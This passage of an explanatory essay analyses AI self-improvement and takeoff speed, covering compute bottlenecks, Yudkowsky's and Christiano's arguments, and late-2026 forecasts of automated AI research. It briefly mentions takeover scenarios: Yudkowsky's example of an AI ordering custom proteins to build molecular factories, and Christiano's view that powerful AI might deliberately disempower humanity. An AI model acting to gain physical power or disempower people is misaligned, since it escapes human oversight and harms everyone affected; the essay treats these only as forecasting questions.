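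The difference comes from how prices changed. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of their spending fell, so they seem to have substituted computing for labour. But the largest models grew faster than computing became cheaper, so an experiment on that scale became more expensive relative to wages. Labour's share still fell, which suggests that companies could not replace these experiments with people.

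Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and on rough guesses about wages and chips. The second is especially weak because Whitfill and Wu knew the split between research and training at only one company in one year, where research used a third as much computing as training, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore comes out the same in every year, so one of the two inputs whose relationship they were trying to measure never varies. The first estimate is also doubtful, because if researchers needed only computing power, taking the size of the largest models into account should not have changed the result, but it changed it completely.

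In the intermediate case, where σ equals 1, a shortage of computing slows progress but never stops it. Ho and Whitfill then multiply *r* by labour's share of research input. With a share of one-third, their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, and the loop no longer accelerates. In the simple model, the average λ and β give *a* = −0.01 and *b* = 1.40. The total exponent is 1.39, so software reaches infinity in a finite time. Dividing *b* by three lowers the total to about 0.46, and software then grows a little more slowly than the square of time. AI would still help a great deal, because a constant number of human researchers would produce only roughly linear growth.

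A limit on the speed-up may also be very high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case where σ is about 0.83, as economists often assume. Unlimited AI labour of any quality could then speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. Growth does not explode in this model, but a year's progress would take about 12 days at the limit.

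Later work has narrowed the question but not answered it. Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. If they do, better algorithms will not relieve the shortage of compute, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might make these predictions more accurate.

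*TasteVal* measured how far better judgement can replace computing. If Opus 5.5 did as well throughout a laboratory as it did on the eight tasks, its judgement would be equivalent to having 2.3 times as much computing for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025, much faster than OpenAI's stock of computers had grown in the years before. These results count against a σ of zero. They don't show how the models would do on experiments at the scale of the largest training runs, and some experiments will still be necessary however good the models' judgement becomes.

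An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power was scarce in 2026. In August the company restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons, and the following week the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on that class of models fell by 59%. Researchers working on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. They evidently had plenty of experiments waiting to run, and more agents would presumably have added to the backlog. Ho and Whitfill propose a more direct test, in which a company would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much their progress differed.

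### Tasks and training runs that hold up the rest

Computing power would matter less if the main obstacle were work that AI cannot do. In Tadepalli's task-based model, people concentrate on the tasks AI has not yet learned. The share of tasks that AI can do sets a ceiling on research output, however cheap AI labour becomes. Tadepalli assumes that extra output on one task can partly make up for a shortfall on another. The ceilings below are multiples of what the same people could do without AI, first under that assumption and then under the stricter one that no task can make up for any other.

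| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling on Tadepalli's assumption | Ceiling if tasks cannot replace one another |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 6 times | 2 times |
| 90% | about 370 times | 10 times |
| 99% | about 130,000 times | 100 times |

The loop can therefore accelerate without reaching full automation if the last human tasks disappear quickly enough. Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI was taking over tasks, and other studies to estimate how quickly it was becoming cheaper to run. He expressed both as returns comparable to *r*, and the loop sustains itself only if both are above 1. The return on taking over tasks was 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the return on efficiency was 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from the range of uncertainty, the loop sustained itself in 49% of cases.

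Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, so the faster growth in time horizons that METR reported in November would not change the result much. Better data on efficiency would, since existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of the simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency, but it did so 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest growth. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so 49% is probably too high if computing power is a serious bottleneck.

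Training data are another possible limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models increasingly learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research suits this approach better than biology does, since an agent can often change a training method and measure the result within hours.

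The largest training runs take three months or more, which limits how short the generation time can be. Suppose a company needs six months to produce a new model and spends three of them on training. If AI did everything else instantly, the company would still only double its pace. In Chan and colleagues' calculation of the tenfold speed-up, the third doubling of efficiency takes 2.6 months and the ninth about 15 days. Much of that progress would have to happen while the largest training run was still under way.

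AI companies can reduce the delay from long training runs to some extent by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main run, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same level of ability in a shorter run. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how far these approaches can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs slow progress. If companies use each efficiency gain to train a more capable model, their runs will stay as long as before.

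### Where the loop stood in late 2026

The AI companies had become strongly self-improving by the 2002 definition, though only to a moderate degree. Better models did more of the research and, at least at Anthropic, probably made it faster. The case for this label is stronger for the AI companies than for chip design, where Yudkowsky guessed that much faster computers would make little difference. It is weaker for Google DeepMind, which measured no significant speed-up as late as October.

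On Yudkowsky's first list, the companies were between the third and fourth stages. AI had taken over much of the work and chose experiments better than experts did on some tasks, but people still decided which problems were worth solving. Their position on the second list is harder to judge. An AI that finds a better training method may well enable its successor to find improvements that it could not find itself, but the published figures cover only tasks, code and spending, not where the important ideas came from.

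The loop could not yet run on its own. Chan and colleagues concluded in September that the productivity gains from automation were not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching that level. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the following year. But companies were adding computing power at the same time, so the record of 2026 cannot show what AI would have achieved without the extra computing power. To find out, a company would have to keep its staff and computers constant long enough to see whether progress still sped up, and no company has had a reason to try this.

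## What the distinction implies for takeoff speed

Takeoff speed usually means how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Estimating it from the distinction between weakly and strongly self-improving processes also requires assumptions about how hard intelligence is to improve and how soon an AI can use each improvement. In 2002 Yudkowsky used the distinction only to reject the growth rate of human culture as a guide to AI.

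The usual definition of takeoff speed has vague start and end points, so Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring it by progress in physical technology. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve technologies such as batteries, materials and robots. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old pace, these fields would then make in each calendar year. Cotra suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon but worry little about it would give a low number, which would mean they disagree with more worried people about takeoff speed rather than about when AI will arrive.

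### Bottleneck or breakthrough

Yudkowsky's positive case for a fast takeoff, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts from the hominids, whose intelligence kept rising under steady natural selection. If intelligence gained is plotted against the total selection applied, he thought, the curve is a straight line or bends slightly upward. He then imagined a mind that climbs the same curve by its own efforts, so that its current intelligence determines how fast it climbs. He expected such a mind, without outside help, either to get stuck low on the curve or to climb ever faster. A few minds in between might improve slowly and steadily, but they would be moving towards the point where the climb accelerates.

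A short calculation shows how much of this follows from the shape of the curve. Let *W* be the total work that has gone into improving a mind, and let its intelligence be W^q. If an outside process does the same amount of work every year, intelligence grows as t^q. If the mind does the work itself, at a rate proportional to its intelligence, then

dW/dt = s · W^q

where *s* is the work that one unit of intelligence does in a year. This is the simple model with *q* as its total exponent, so a straight line (*q* = 1) gives exponential growth and a steeper curve leads to infinity in a finite time.

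If the rate of improvement is proportional to intelligence, with slope s, the doubling time is 0.69/s years. If selection needed a million years to do one unit of work, and a mind at W = 1 works no faster, its intelligence would take 690,000 years to double. The explosion therefore depends on the AI making improvements far faster than natural selection does. This is reasonable to expect, since human engineers already do so, but the evidence for it does not come from the hominid record.

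The equation also contains no bottleneck, because even a weak mind keeps improving, but slowly. A mind gets stuck only if improvements come in steps and it isn't capable of finding the next one, however long it tries. EURISKO was in roughly this position with its own control loop. Yudkowsky's *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, describes this kind of process better. If *k* is below 1, a single improvement from outside produces 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in total, including itself. That is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *k* is 1 or above, the total has no limit. Because a small change in *k* near 1 has such a large effect, Yudkowsky thought the border between the two outcomes need not be wide.

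If *k* is only just above 1, however, growth can be very slow when each round takes months, so Yudkowsky's fast takeoff needs both a *k* well above 1 and short rounds.

He was vague about what would start the climb to superintelligence and how long it would take. The trigger might be a basic discovery by the researchers, a population of self-modifying programs, or unprecedented spending on computing, and the climb might then take years, months, days or seconds. He argued that an AI that needed centuries would not matter much because some later project would overtake it. His forecast is therefore about the fastest of many projects, so a long list of stalled AIs is weak evidence against it.

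### What the argument assumes

One premise is that intelligence can keep improving past the human level. The hominid record cannot show this, since it ends with humans. Yudkowsky had earlier argued that a limit at exactly the human level would be a strange coincidence, and he added that psychology suggests our brains are far from the best possible design. For example, most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and people play chess with a visual system that evolved to pick out tigers on the savanna. This premise is the safest of his, and Claude Opus 5.5's results against human experts in *TasteVal* lend it some support.

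A weaker premise is that improving an AI is about as hard as improving a hominid brain. Yudkowsky himself thought the curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers were "almost certainly different". Engineers have foresight, which natural selection lacks. But evolution was modifying brains that already worked, and it could test huge numbers of variants at once, whereas an AI company pays for every large training run. Nobody knows how to rewrite a model's weights by hand, so companies mainly look for better ways to train the next model, whereas a seed AI would edit its own source code. Estimates of the returns to research effort are a better guide to the difficulty than hominid fossils, because they come from AI research itself, but they lie on both sides of the threshold.

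The argument also requires the AI to reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Reinvested every hour, the second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, so a rational AI would improve its code first. The arithmetic holds only while the hourly gains continue. In 2026, producing a substantially better model took months. Most of the loops that took hours changed scaffolds, and their gains tapered off.

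Finally, Yudkowsky assumed that a superintelligent AI could soon gain great power over the physical world. In his example, the AI becomes clever enough to predict the structure of proteins, orders custom-made ones from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved structure prediction in 2020 without improving itself, and no molecular factories followed. This suggests that milestones he imagined close together can be far apart, though it does not refute his scenario, because designing such machines is much harder than predicting the shape of a protein.

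### People on the border

Since 2013, AI's role in research has grown gradually, and at Anthropic it has probably sped up progress without causing an intelligence explosion. At first sight, this record does not look like a choice between stalling and taking off.

Yudkowsky's prediction, however, was about a mind without outside help, and an AI company has thousands of people providing that help. His example of the nuclear pile shows the effect of outside help. Before the pile became self-sustaining, Fermi's team pulled the rod out six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then settled at a higher value. A pile with a steady outside supply of neutrons settles like this whenever *k* is below 1, because the level is proportional to 1/(1 − k).

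We can treat human researchers as the outside supply. If AI makes a company progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, *k* is about 0.4; for a tenfold speed-up, it is 0.9. This estimate is crude because it treats all improvements as equal and assumes that people contribute at a constant rate. But it shows that progress can speed up gradually while the loop still cannot run by itself. The gradual rise of AI's share therefore fits Yudkowsky's border about as well as it fits his critics' views.

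The calculation also suggests that an observer would get a warning, since the pace of progress would have multiplied several times before *k* reached 1. The length of the warning depends on how fast *k* rises. A border that spans a narrow range of *k* takes years to cross if *k* rises by 0.01 a month, but very little time if one new training method adds 0.3. *k* may also rise faster as progress speeds up.

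### A gradual takeoff that is still fast

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the main alternative in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises it as a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

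Christiano argues that weaker self-improvement loops come before stronger ones. Before anyone has an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will have one that is mediocre at it but still worth using. Research will therefore have sped up considerably by the time the excellent one arrives, so the last improvement will add less than it would have in a world without AI. Astral Codex Ten describes a later version by Tom Davidson, in which the first coding assistants speed up research a little and near-human systems do the vast majority of it. The early stages then take slightly less time than they would have on the old trend, and the late stages take much less.

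People often call this a slow takeoff, which is misleading. If each doubling of world output takes half as long as the one before, successive doublings could take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, and so on. The four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, as Christiano predicted, but output becomes infinite four years after the four-year doubling ends. In the simple model, this pattern corresponds to a total exponent of 2. A strongly self-improving process can therefore pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff before its output becomes infinite.

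In a 2021 debate with Christiano about the essay, Yudkowsky objected that small differences near a threshold can have large effects. The gliders and prototypes that came before the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not make powered flights at a fifth of its speed. Chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain, but nothing close to a tenth of human technology. Christiano's essay had already addressed the chimpanzee example. It argued that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to build technology, so there was no selection pressure to make the most of a half-developed talent for it, whereas AI companies want useful products and will exploit any partial ability.

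Christiano seems to have been right about how the companies would behave, since they put mediocre coding agents to work as soon as they had them. Yudkowsky has a good point about measuring takeoff by world output, because regulation and slow adoption could keep output close to its old trend while AI improved explosively inside a few laboratories. People would then feel reassured by the absence of a four-year doubling in output when they had no good reason to be.

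Yudkowsky and Christiano also compared odds on AI reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance, and Christiano at first gave it less than 4%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's general expectation of sudden jumps, but it is only one case, and self-improvement had little to do with it.

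In 2022 Christiano also expected that by the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI has come close to doubling the pace of research at one company. Chan and colleagues give reasons why AI research might be automated sooner than other work. It is almost entirely digital and has many clear measures of success, automating it brings a large competitive advantage, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. A longer lead would give the rest of the economy less warning.

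Christiano thought a gradual takeoff could still come soon and be dangerous. At the time of the debate he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, and in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he accepted that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately disempowering humanity. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He and Yudkowsky agree that gains in AI will reach the improver, but disagree about whether the effect builds up smoothly, and so about how *b* changes over time.

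### One project or the whole economy

Hanson expects a fast takeoff too, but one spread over the whole economy. Yudkowsky summarizes Hanson's view, while warning that Hanson had not confirmed the summary as fair. In this summary, any single AI is tiny beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so it improves mainly through discoveries made elsewhere. The first human-level AIs are expensive and do only a small part of the world's thinking. As they become cheaper, they do more of it, and growth speeds up until the economy takes between a month and a year to double.

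Part of the dispute is about which precedents to use. Hanson compares AI with farming and industry, Kurzweil extends Moore's law, and a commenter Yudkowsky came across classed the whole idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have "a 0% success rate". Yudkowsky argued that when everyone finds a different comparison obvious, the new case is probably too unlike the old ones for any of them to work. He thought Hanson's range of doubling times claimed more than anyone could know, though he conceded that "I don't know, so you can't know either!" is a suspicious way to argue. The distinction between strong and weak self-improvement is relevant to this disagreement, which depends on whether unchanging brains were what limited growth in the earlier periods.

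The rest of the dispute is about what counts as part of the self-improving system. Hanson's argument requires that no single project contribute much to progress in AI. That was plausible for a small laboratory in 2008, but less so for a company running the millions of expert-level AI researchers that Chan and colleagues envisage. Such a company might do more AI research than the rest of the world combined. It would still depend on others for chips and electricity, so Hanson's argument still holds for the slower feedback loops that involve factories.

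Several companies are close to the frontier, but growth may still not be shared among them. Ord points out that self-improvement widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If the leader is progressing at ten times the old pace, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The rival may go through the same acceleration three months later, but a great deal could happen in between. Theft would narrow the gap, and Christiano told Patel there was a good chance that very powerful systems, or the techniques for building them, would leak or be stolen.

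### Reasons to expect a long wait

Other researchers doubt that intelligence is the main bottleneck. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had founded a company to automate work, did not expect full automation before about 2045 and thought an intelligence explosion implausible. They still expected the economy to double every year or two once AI could do all the work, because that growth would come from building ever more computers, robots and factories to work alongside the AI. It would not require AI to make itself much more intelligent on a fixed stock of computers.

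Erdil gave such late dates because he thought acting as an agent, over long and varied tasks, was much harder than specialised reasoning. AI agents have since improved quickly at long tasks, at least in software. By November 2026 his median date for full automation had moved to 2040.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, makes a different objection in a comment on Anthropic's figures. He argues that handing tasks to AI is several steps away from an intelligence explosion, because automating a task does not automate the process it belongs to, and automating the process does not guarantee faster progress. He cites the precedent of software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. These teams release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much better off their users are. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand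 well enough to specify as a task, and people to remain a bottleneck because the essential work between those tasks is hard to specify.

Narayanan adds that science as a whole has slowed by most measures while individual researchers have become more productive. AI could make the slowdown worse if everyone consults similar models and arrives at similar ideas.

METR's study weakens one part of this argument, because METR estimated the pace of progress at Anthropic and not just how much work the company delegates. But the estimate covers well-specified tasks, where Narayanan expects AI to do well. His is the sceptical position most relevant to the distinction. He accepts that AI's gains reach part of the improver but doubts that they reach the part that decides what is worth doing. He also welcomes the human bottleneck as a way to keep control, and thinks regulators would do better to target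 a fully closed loop than to limit computing power.

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay on the economist Noah Smith's blog, that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. Smith (2026) doubts, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that AI safety debates should centre on whether one will occur.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Some forecasts estimate what would happen once AI research is fully automated, without estimating when that will be. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought made such a forecast for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. They estimated about a 60% chance that it would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. Their model has three main inputs: how much progress speeds up when automation is complete,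 the returns to research effort, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

The AI Futures Project, a small group known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, tries to date the steps as well. Its model starts with an "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they first dated this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but nobody knew which horizon would be long enough. They now prefer to estimate how many times as fast engineers work with AI, and to extrapolate the excess over 1. If engineers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI and the excess doubled every six months, they would work 2 times as fast after six months, 3 times after a year, 5 times after 18 months and 9 times after two years.

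Such a model depends heavily on its authors' judgement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because a new Claude model impressed him so much that he cut the required time horizon from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

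METR's study of Anthropic led to a larger revision, because its central estimates imply that AI multiplies the company's pace by about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) found in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The evidence is thin for so large a revision, because even if the estimate of AI's share of the acceleration is right, METR's range for the overall speed-up allows a multiple from about 1.2 to 2.1.

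ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests another assumption in the same model. The post divides research judgement into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results will still hold at full scale, which AI can practise because it soon finds out whether it was right. The other is telling whether a measurable gain is a real one, outside the benchmark. The AI Futures model has judgement improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If both skills improve that fast, the modified model predicts AI that beats the top experts in June 2027. If the second skill improves by only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029. Nothing else about the loop has changed, so a single skill that is hard to practise accounts for 20 months.

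In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, agreed on more than Patel had expected. They differed mainly over the likelihood of an explosion in which AI keeps improving AI with a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Erdil described it as a loop that continues through many factors of ten and yields something like ten years of progress in six months. He thought the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He expected AI's present weaknesses, such as needing a large amount of data to learn anything, to disappear soon once AI does all the research.

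| Forecaster | Forecast | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | about a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence by November 2027 | no deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's estimate for one company, and fast gains in research judgement |
| ronbodkin | AI that beats top experts in February 2029 | slow gains in judgement that is hard to test |
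| Kokotajlo | over 50% chance of a software explosion before 2029 | high returns on a fixed stock of computers |
| Erdil | 10–20% chance of the same; median of 2040 for full automation | returns that fade, or shortages of computing and data |
| Davidson and Houlden | 60% chance of three years' progress in under one, once automation is complete | returns to research effort and the limits of software |

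These forecasters could all agree that the AI companies are strongly self-improving and still make forecasts more than a decade apart. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about returns and about how much limits on computing power and data will slow research. The two versions of the AI Futures model differ in how they treat one bottleneck. Generation time matters most for forecasts of a takeoff in weeks. A three-month training run hardly affects a forecast of two years, but it rules out many forecasts of two months unless AI can improve an existing model without a new run.

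The distinction is decisive only when someone treats the past as a limit on takeoff speed. Hanson's range of doubling times comes from eras in which human brains did not change, and Narayanan's precedent comes from firms in which people still direct the work. Either may be right, but each would need to show that the comparison still holds when whatever does the improving changes.

Some of the disagreement should become easier to judge within a year. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If people are still doing an essential part of the research at the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's central forecast will have been wrong, though he allowed that full automation might take until 2028 or 2029.
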